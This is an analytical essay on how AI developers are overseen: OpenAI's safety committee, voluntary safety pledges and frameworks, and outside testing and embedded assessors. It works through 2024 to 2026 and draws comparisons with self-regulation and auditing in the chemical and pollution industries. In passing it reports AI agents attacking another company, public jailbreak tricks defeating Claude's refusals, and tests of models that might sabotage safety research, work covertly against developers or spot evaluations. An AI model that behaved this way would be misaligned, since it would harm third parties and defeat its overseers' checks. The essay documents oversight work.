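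Motives are hard to prove, so it is better to judge an oversight structure by its effects. The best evidence of an effect is a decision that managers would have made differently without the structure. No such evidence emerged for OpenAI's committee in 2024. It reviewed the o1 models, but the company released them three days before the board approved the committee's new terms, so Altman and several senior employees presumably still belonged to it during the review. The first public evidence came in May 2026, when Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays, which suggests that it was more than symbolic by then.

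At the hearing, Helen Toner suggested another test, which is whether a safety team helps to plan a product or gets it "a couple of weeks before a launch deadline". By that standard, the testing of GPT-4o looks closer to a formality, even if the testers did their jobs well. A company's behaviour after public attention fades is also useful evidence, because it has little reason to keep paying for a team it created for show but will replace a leader who leaves if it depends on the team's work.

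Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's nonprofit board and the SSC in September 2026, wants outsiders to judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). This sensible standard also applies to his own committee. OpenAI's new programme for outside assessors will be an early test. Altman had promised the assessors "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

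### What the changes did to oversight

Whatever OpenAI's reasons for reorganising, its new structures gave officials something specific to ask about. Warren and Trahan devoted much of their August 2024 letter to bodies that the company had named. OpenAI had said that a Deployment Safety Board would approve powerful models, so they asked how powerful a model had to be to need approval and how the Deployment Safety Board made its decisions. They asked for a flowchart of the review process showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. They also requested a list of any investigations by the board of directors' new audit committee into Altman's conflicts of interest.

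No official is known to have publicly questioned a member of the SSC in 2024. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, none of the four witnesses at the September hearing belonged to the SSC, although OpenAI had announced the SSC's new role the day before. The SSC became more useful to outsiders later. California wrote it into the 2025 agreement, lawyers questioned its chair under oath in 2026, and the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn addressed their open letter to it.

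A company can also point to a committee when officials ask questions. When Jason Kwon replied to the five senators, he cited the SSC and its continuing review of OpenAI's processes. The review was on its 64th day, and the committee could only make recommendations, so Kwon was offering the senators an unfinished review as an answer. OpenAI published the recommendations in September, but not what the committee had found wrong, so the senators still could not tell whether the safeguards they had asked about had been adequate.

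Environmental economists have studied whether companies can reduce official scrutiny in this way. Innes and Sam (2008) note that a company may cut pollution voluntarily in the hope of fewer inspections and penalties. OpenAI was not subject to inspections in 2024, and citing the committee did not stop the letters. Grassley wrote the day after Kwon's reply, and Warren and Trahan wrote a week after that, basing further questions on Kwon's statements.

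Dissolving a team makes oversight harder because officials lose a contact and a record of who was responsible for what. The clearest case from 2024 is Superalignment's closure. By the time the senators asked about OpenAI's promise of computing power, there was no longer a team whose resources could be checked against it. Few officials had working contacts on such teams, and none is known to have lost one when a team closed that year.

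The people who leave can partly make up for this by talking. Saunders told the senators that Superalignment "no longer exists" and that its leaders had resigned after struggling to get resources. But he had left in February 2024, before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so he had no first-hand knowledge of the tests that most concerned the senators. The longer former employees have been gone, the less they know about current practice. The problem of the lost record returned in August 2026, when the Financial Times and OpenAI disagreed about whether the Preparedness team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If the company and the press cannot agree on whether there is a team, an official who wants to know who classified a dangerous model has trouble finding the right person to ask.

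A company's written rules can help regulators enforce a later law, because regulators can check whether the company followed them. No authority is known to have enforced a developer's safety rules in 2024. SB 1047 would have allowed this, but Newsom vetoed the bill. The nearest example involved OpenAI's restrictions on departing staff rather than its safety rules. Those restrictions were in writing, so the whistleblowers could show the SEC the exact clauses they believed were illegal.

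The SSC shows how a company's voluntary self-regulation can become the basis for binding outside control. In September 2024, OpenAI was free to weaken or abolish the committee. A year later, California required OpenAI to keep the committee's previously announced power to halt releases as a condition of the restructuring. It is easier for a state to make a company keep a committee it has publicly praised than to make it create a new one.

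The prospect of being held to their written commitments gives companies a reason to write less down. In its September 2024 announcement, OpenAI promised a new safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches". Such criteria make a framework more useful to safety staff, but they also make a breach easier to prove. Once a law requires companies to follow their own rules, as California's has since January 2026, a cautious lawyer will prefer vague wording such as "appropriate testing" to a specific commitment such as "four weeks of testing".

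## Voluntary commitments and how far they were kept

A company that promises "appropriate testing" can hardly break its word, since almost any test might count. Five things make a promise checkable:

1. It names an act, such as publishing a document.
2. It sets a date.
3. It includes a measure, so that people can agree on how much is enough.
4. Someone other than the company's managers can see the result.
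5. Breaking it costs the company something.

The effect of a penalty for breaking a promise depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose that keeping a promise costs a company 10, and that it would lose 40 in customers, staff and political goodwill if people found out it had broken the promise. On money alone, the company does better by breaking it whenever the chance of discovery is below 25 percent. A heavy penalty therefore achieves little if outsiders cannot check what the company does.

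A voluntary commitment can fail just because it has no deadline. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four large developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Politico reported the following April that three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). The institute knew what access it had, but without a deadline, a company could always reply that it was still working on it.

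### The 20 percent pledge

OpenAI's pledge of computing power looked unusually precise. In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, the company promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for aligning superintelligence, which implies an end date of July 2027.

The number was less precise than it looked, because OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that the Superalignment team never learned how to calculate its share either. The source gave three possible readings. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power a year:

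- At 20 percent in each of the four years, the work would get 80 units in all.
- At 5 percent a year, it would get 20 units, a quarter as much.
- At 1 or 2 percent a year for three years, with the rest in the fourth, it would also get 20 units, but almost nothing until mid-2026.

On the third reading, OpenAI could have starved the team for three years and still been on schedule.

Kahn's sources said that instead of 20 percent, the team got a much smaller share of the ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but executives routinely refused this team's requests. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. The sources spoke anonymously and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike had made the same complaint under his own name.

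None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise, because in May 2024 it had more than three years left to keep it. But if OpenAI meant to give this research a fifth of its computing power, it is hard to see why it would refuse the researchers spare chips in the first year.

When OpenAI reaffirmed the pledge that summer, the wording changed:

| Version | Share of what | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
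| Announcement, July 2023 | Computing power "secured to date" | Four years | Aligning superintelligence |
| Jason Kwon's letter, 31 July 2024 | Computing resources OpenAI "had secured" | "Multi-year" | AI safety across the company |
| Sam Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "The computing resources" | None given | Safety efforts across the company |

Both later versions changed the figure to "at least" 20 percent, but they dropped the end date and allowed far more kinds of work to count. Bloomberg made the same mistake as the senators, describing the pledge as "20% of its computing resources".

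In the U.S. Senate letter, the senators asked what percentage OpenAI was actually allocating if it did not plan to honour the pledge. Kwon replied that OpenAI was honouring it, so he did not have to give a figure.

In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, but under the 2024 wording OpenAI could presumably count monitoring towards it. Because OpenAI's computing capacity has grown many times over since 2023, monitoring alone might be enough to fulfil the pledge, even if no additional chips went to the research the pledge was originally about.

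### A promise too vague to break

In the White House commitments of 2023, companies also promised to "empower" their trust and safety teams. Here is how the two promises compare:

| Test | 20 percent of computing power | Empowering trust and safety teams |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Clear at first, then much broader | Unclear |
| Date | July 2027, later dropped | None |
| Measure | A percentage of an unpublished amount | None |
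| Someone who can see | Staff, who spoke to the press | Staff, if they can agree on what to look for |
| Cost of breaking it | Bad publicity and awkward questions | Very little |

OpenAI's pledge did badly on several tests but much better than the other pledge. It included a number, which made it specific enough for staff to say it had not been kept and for senators to ask about it. As a result, OpenAI drew more criticism than the other signatories, whose commitment was vaguely worded.

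The promise was too vague to grade as written, so Wang and colleagues set their own test. A company passed if it publicly identified a trust and safety team and indicated that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Google and Inflection passed, while OpenAI and the 13 other signatories failed. Inflection earned the point for what it had written about its procedures, even though most of its staff had left for Microsoft in March 2024.

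### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on all eight commitments. They used the commitments' own wording to divide them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, which gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 363 scores. The whole group then discussed the remaining 117 until they agreed.

A company earned a point only if something it had published by 31 December 2024 showed that it met the indicator. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to disclose.

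The 16 companies scored an average of 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
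| Marking sound and images made by AI | 92% |
| Publishing reports on new models | 64% |
| Researching societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top figure overstates the companies' performance, because those that made no audio or image models got the points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 83.9 percent, still the best result on the list.

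The bottom row, on protecting model weights, has two figures because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. The introduction reports an average of 17 percent and lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, but Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores, which raises the average to 22.9 percent. This is the weakest area either way, and the discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one percentage point.

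The red-teaming results are more worrying, because the companies' first promise was to attack their models to find dangers. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk on the list. Some of the low scores reflect sparse documentation, though. Adobe wrote that it red-teamed its Firefly image model, but got no point for internal testing because it was unclear which risks the tests covered.

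The study's main limit is that it gave no credit for work a company kept private. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reports, required companies to publish anything. A zero for protecting model weights may mean that a company left them exposed, or that it did not want to reveal its security measures to potential thieves.

The method can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also left out press reports, so OpenAI could come first at the end of a year in which it had dissolved two safety teams.

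The scores are best read as the share of commitments for which a company published any evidence. An average of about half is poor by that standard, because the companies controlled both what they did and what they published about it. The study cannot show whether the commitments changed the companies' behaviour, because a company might have done the same things without signing.

### The Seoul commitments

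Sixteen companies signed the next large set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had arranged the commitments, which came with a deadline. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

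Companies that had not yet published a frontier safety framework agreed to do so before a summit in France in early 2025. Each framework had to explain how the company would measure the risks of its models, at what level it would consider severe risks "intolerable", and how it would keep risks below that level. The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" in the most extreme circumstances.

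The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Three days earlier the British government had added more companies to the list, several of them Chinese, as MLex (2025) reported. The original 16 had the following record:

- Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before Seoul. Naver followed in June 2024, and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta and Microsoft around the start of February 2025, most of them within days of the deadline.
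- xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models. It missed its own three-month target for finishing the document and published a final version in August.
- IBM and Samsung had published documents by March 2025, both of which appear in the spring edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). But METR did not include either company in the list of 12 with frameworks that it gave that December.
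- Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu were not on the December list either.

Nine of the 16 companies clearly met the deadline, or 12 on a generous count that includes drafts and late or disputed documents. That is a fairly good record for a promise with no penalty for breaking it. It probably helped that anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, and that ministers and reporters were about to gather for a summit.

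The companies did less well on what the frameworks had to contain. According to METR's December edition, the frameworks of Amazon, Naver and xAI give conditions for halting a release but none for halting development, and Cohere's gives conditions for neither. All four companies had promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model in extreme circumstances. METR also finds no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere and Naver, though Cohere's concentrates on more ordinary harms, such as malware and insecure code.

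Publishing a framework is also easier for a company than keeping its other safety commitments. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it for about three weeks. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was meeting them. It had labelled the first version experimental, and the commitments did not define "release", so the two sides could disagree about whether the March version counted as one.

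### How a frontier safety framework works

A framework is a set of if-then rules. The company imagines how a model could contribute to a disaster, describes the ability the model would need, and tests for it. If a model has that ability, or the company cannot rule it out, the company must add safeguards before going further.

Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR quotes it as covering models that could "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. A higher threshold covers substantial help for state weapons programmes.

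Anthropic first applied the safeguards for CBRN-3 in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. The company added programs that scan the model's conversations in real time and block answers that could help someone build a weapon. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need longer to copy them, which would give staff more time to notice.

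OpenAI uses two levels. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, while one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The second rule became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI slowed work on Astra after seeing evidence that the model might be at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* calls this evidence preliminary. According to Constantin, OpenAI also paused some of its frontier training, while Anthropic saw no need to do the same.

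That pause is good evidence that a framework can affect what a company does, even when following it costs money. It is weaker evidence that a voluntary framework can, because California had by then made it illegal for a large developer to break its own framework, and OpenAI's models had just attacked another company.

The rules also leave a lot to judgement. OpenAI's safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Tests can miss an ability if the testers do not try hard enough to bring it out, and only seven of the 12 frameworks in METR's survey deal with that problem.

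### Revising the rules

All 12 frameworks allow for updates. Updates are necessary because the companies wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience with dangerous models, but they also let each company change the rules it has to follow.

OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original covered persuasion, the risk on which GPT-4o had reportedly exceeded the company's standards. The new version dropped persuasion and left it to other policies, such as OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning. (Google DeepMind went the other way that September and added a threshold for harmful manipulation.)

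A second change allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides whether it has met most of them.

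Anthropic narrowed its security rules in May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. The safeguards the model would soon need no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, meaning staff with special access or the skill to get it. The change may have been reasonable, since such people are very hard to stop, but its timing shows the problem with voluntary rules, which a company can relax just before they take effect.

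Anthropic made a much larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, its policy had committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. The new version no longer committed Anthropic to do this alone. Instead, the company promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if it both led the field and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to be bound by such promises while competitors raced ahead.

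Kaplan was right that if the most careful developer stops and the others do not, the public may end up with equally dangerous models from less careful companies. Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, but it could hope then that other companies or governments would adopt similar limits, and by 2026 few had. Still, a promise to stop only matters when stopping would hurt the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation came closer.

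The company changed its policy openly, which is better than quietly ignoring the old one. An open change lets outsiders object, though they cannot prevent it. California's SB 53 changes little here, since a company may still weaken its framework if it explains why.

### Independent grades

Several organisations now grade the frameworks, and the grades are low. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and two colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them.

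The 12 frameworks scored between 8 and 35 percent. Almost none of the companies quantified how much risk they would accept, clearly described when they would pause development, or had a systematic way to look for unknown dangers. A company that adopted the best existing practice from each framework would have scored 52 percent.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, uses a broader method for its *AI Safety Index*. It collects public documents and sends the companies a questionnaire, and a panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including its safety framework. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or slightly worse. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an AI system from causing an existential catastrophe.

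These results are compatible with OpenAI's very different score of 83.3 percent in the White House study, because a company can keep an easy promise and still be badly prepared. Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had published evidence of meeting a minimal version of each promise, while the SaferAI researchers compared its written rules with good practice in aviation or nuclear power.

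Both organisations want stricter rules for AI, and the experts' letter grades depend heavily on personal judgement. SaferAI's criteria are easier to check, though a reader might object that researchers in a 15-year-old field cannot yet estimate risks the way aviation engineers do. Both gradings are based mainly on what companies have written, so they cannot show whether staff follow a framework in the week before a launch. Both were published before Anthropic's February 2026 revision.

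### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried something similar a generation earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the industry's reputation. The American trade association responded in the late 1980s with a programme called Responsible Care, which required members to accept a set of principles and detailed codes on subjects such as pollution, accidents and communication with neighbours.

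The programme was more specific than the White House commitments, and companies had to join it to belong to the association. But members reported on their own progress, nobody outside the companies had to check those reports, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether members of Responsible Care had improved faster than other companies between 1987 and 1996. They used the annual reports that American law required plants to file on their releases of listed toxic chemicals, whether or not the owner was a member. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

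King and Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, had not improved their environmental performance faster than non-members, and if anything had improved more slowly. They concluded that an industry finds it hard to regulate itself without explicit penalties. Heavy polluters have the most to gain from the reputation that membership brings, and if nobody checks, they can join without paying for the improvements.

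Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later estimated that membership in Responsible Care raised plants' toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants between 1988 and 2001. But in a separate study they found that membership sharply reduced industrial accidents. One explanation is that the programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest, since an accident is expensive for the company that has it, whereas much of the harm from legal pollution falls on other people.

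Many of the dangers at issue with AI are more like accidents than steady pollution. A developer whose model attacks another company faces lawsuits and public anger, so it already has reasons to prevent that. It has less reason to worry about harms that are hard to trace to it, such as its model helping someone who builds a weapon two years later, or about a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

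The number of companies also differs. The chemical association had well over a hundred members, and a small one could cut corners unnoticed. Promises can be easier to enforce among a handful of frontier developers, which can watch each other closely, hire each other's staff and complain in public when a rival breaks its word. But a small group can also abandon a promise together more easily. These developers are racing to release similar products, and the revisions by OpenAI and Anthropic both cite what competitors might do.

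The chemical association began to require outside certification in the mid-2000s, and AI developers accepted independent auditors in their 2026 accord with the White House. But AI still lacks data comparable to what exposed the problem in the chemical industry. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because every plant had to report the same chemicals in the same units. Nearly all the leading American AI developers have signed some set of commitments, so there are few companies to compare them with, and each developer still chooses most of its own tests.

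## External review: who examines, with what access, and who may publish

A developer that chooses its own tests can choose easy ones, so a good result is stronger evidence when it comes from an outside reviewer. But outside reviewers differ greatly in how much a company lets them see and how freely they can report what they find.

The three kinds of review also do different jobs. Model testing measures what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. An audit checks the company's conduct, for example whether it ran every test its safety framework requires. An incident investigation establishes what went wrong after a failure, and why. A company can do well in one and badly in another. It might skip its tests and happen to release a harmless model, or follow all its rules and release a dangerous one because the rules were poor.

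Five things largely determine how much a review is worth:

| | Weaker review | Stronger review |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | The company picks and pays the reviewer | Someone else does both |
| Access | The finished model only | Unreleased models, internal records and staff |
| Timing | A few days before launch | From training onwards, with time to repeat tests |
| Standard | None, or one the company wrote | A published standard with a clear pass mark |
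| Publication | The company approves the report | The reviewer decides, and removes only specific secrets |

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using both the final model and a "railfree" version that apparently had fewer restrictions, along with the model's unedited chain of thought. This was good access for a model test, but METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, though readers still cannot tell whether the approval changed anything.

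### Government testing in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement did not specify how long the testers would have.

The two institutes jointly tested two models that year, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They shared their findings with the developers before release and published reports 28 days after the Claude model launched and 13 days after o1 did.

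The American testers gave each model 40 public hacking exercises. Claude solved 32.5 percent, slightly fewer than the 35 percent solved by the best earlier model in the comparison. OpenAI's o1 solved 45 percent, including three exercises that no comparison model had solved. More worryingly, the testers could usually get Claude to answer questions it should have refused by using tricks that were already public. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, but customers had been using Claude for four weeks before the institutes published the result.

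The institutes were the most financially independent reviewers, because taxpayers funded them and a company could not replace them with a more lenient government tester. Their access was narrower, since they could examine the models but not the companies' records, and so could not check whether OpenAI had followed its own framework. They also had limited time before release, and warned that more time could have changed their findings.

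In their reports, the institutes compared each model with earlier ones but set no pass mark and did not judge whether it was safe enough to release. They also could not have stopped a release, so a company that received an alarming result could have launched the model on schedule.

Testing without that power can still be useful. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the American testers found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another weakness could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

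OpenAI had a reason of its own to fix flaws like these quickly, since customers do not want an attacker to control their computers. A finding that would delay an important model by three months would test a voluntary arrangement much more severely.

Outside testing had become routine at OpenAI by 2025. The company told a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that government institutes and three private groups (METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs) had tested its o3 model, with access to early versions and launch candidates. OpenAI treats this testing as a supplement to the tests its own framework requires.

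The British institute also publishes research on how models behave inside AI companies. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of four models in simulated scenarios, each acting as a research assistant at a frontier developer. The institute's researchers looked for signs that a model would sabotage safety research and examined whether it could tell a test from real use. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, so researchers with access to the company's real records would have stronger evidence.

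### The 30-day window of 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. According to PPC Land (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners". Companies often give partners a model before releasing it publicly, so the government may see it more than 30 days before the public does.

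An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House shortened the window after industry objected. The order states that this part of it cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or approval. *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), a briefing from the accounting firm EY, says a compulsory system would probably need a law from Congress.

Biden's order required companies to report the results of their own tests but gave officials no right to examine a model. Trump's order lets officials examine models that companies provide voluntarily. PPC Land's description of the change as a "full circle" back to Biden's policy is therefore only partly right.

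Thirty days is much longer than the week or so that OpenAI's own team reportedly had to test GPT-4o in 2024. But the classified tests that decide which models qualify cover only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking and very good at biology might not qualify. The public may also learn less than it did in 2024, because EY expects officials to raise their concerns with developers confidentially.

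In May, before the order, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed government testing agreements with the American institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects the leading American developers to take part, if only to avoid stricter rules. Craig McDonogh, a consultant quoted by PPC Land, objects that careful companies will volunteer while careless ones decline without penalty. Both are probably right, which would make the window most useful for the models that already get the most testing.

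Government testers can also come under political pressure. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked staff at the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). A White House that wants American companies to stay ahead of China has an interest in models being released quickly, so public funding alone does not make a tester independent.

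### Who picks the auditor

On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House accord on AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the commitments include independent audits and strong internal controls.

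In December, the companies added deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before some of the standards they need exist. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish.

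Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO*, "Who audits the AI auditors?" Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from a rule that auditors need accreditation, but the question is fair. If each company hires its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to keep the client happy, so the audits will have the same weakness as those in SB 1047.

Some of the best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. Gujarat required many polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

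Their trial covered 473 plants and lasted two years. About half the plants, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four main changes:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor, because the trial assigned one at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent engineers measured a random sample of the auditor's readings again.
- In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more.

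Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors were inventing numbers to help their clients pass.

Auditors in the new system were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same year reported more honestly under the new one. The old system therefore seems to have made ordinary auditors dishonest, so the problem was not just a few bad firms.

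The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. The independent measurements may have mattered just as much, because they created a real risk that auditors who invented numbers would be caught.

Random assignment would be harder to copy in AI. Many firms can measure chimney smoke with standard equipment, but few can tell whether a frontier model is hiding an ability, and those few have different specialities. The other changes do not need many auditors. The companies could pay into a common fund, and a second team could repeat a random sample of the first team's tests. The shortage of auditors might also ease if companies let more outsiders in, because it is hard to learn to examine unreleased models without access to any.

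### Inside OpenAI

Testing a finished model can miss dangers that arise during its development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. It gives three reasons they fall short: some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally, many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, and models may notice that they are being tested. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do embedded evaluation itself. But the first reason fits the attack well, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

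Anthropic was the first of the two companies to pledge that independent evaluators would work inside it with employee-level access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September 2026. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly do the same for software companies, and the delay is reasonable as long as it has a limit.

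At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the pledges might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies gave the evaluators' findings little weight. Seven weeks later, Apollo became one of OpenAI's first four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | How it will work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
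| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

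These are serious organisations with useful assignments, but OpenAI chose all four. Goodfire is the least like an independent reviewer because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods for its assessors.

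The clearest account of the terms of external review is Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The nonprofit accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can also read selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

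OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. If the two sides disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that fails. The committee, which has lacked a source of facts outside the company's management, will also receive the complete report without redactions.

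The public will learn less than the committee. OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models used only internally. This is a serious gap after the Hugging Face attack, because if Transluce found that a similar research model was dangerous, it could tell the committee but not the public or the next potential victim.

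Apollo's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, protect unfavourable findings better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but it cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it looks bad. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

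None of this matches an employee's access, and Transluce says its own access "is not comparable". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an assessor has missed.

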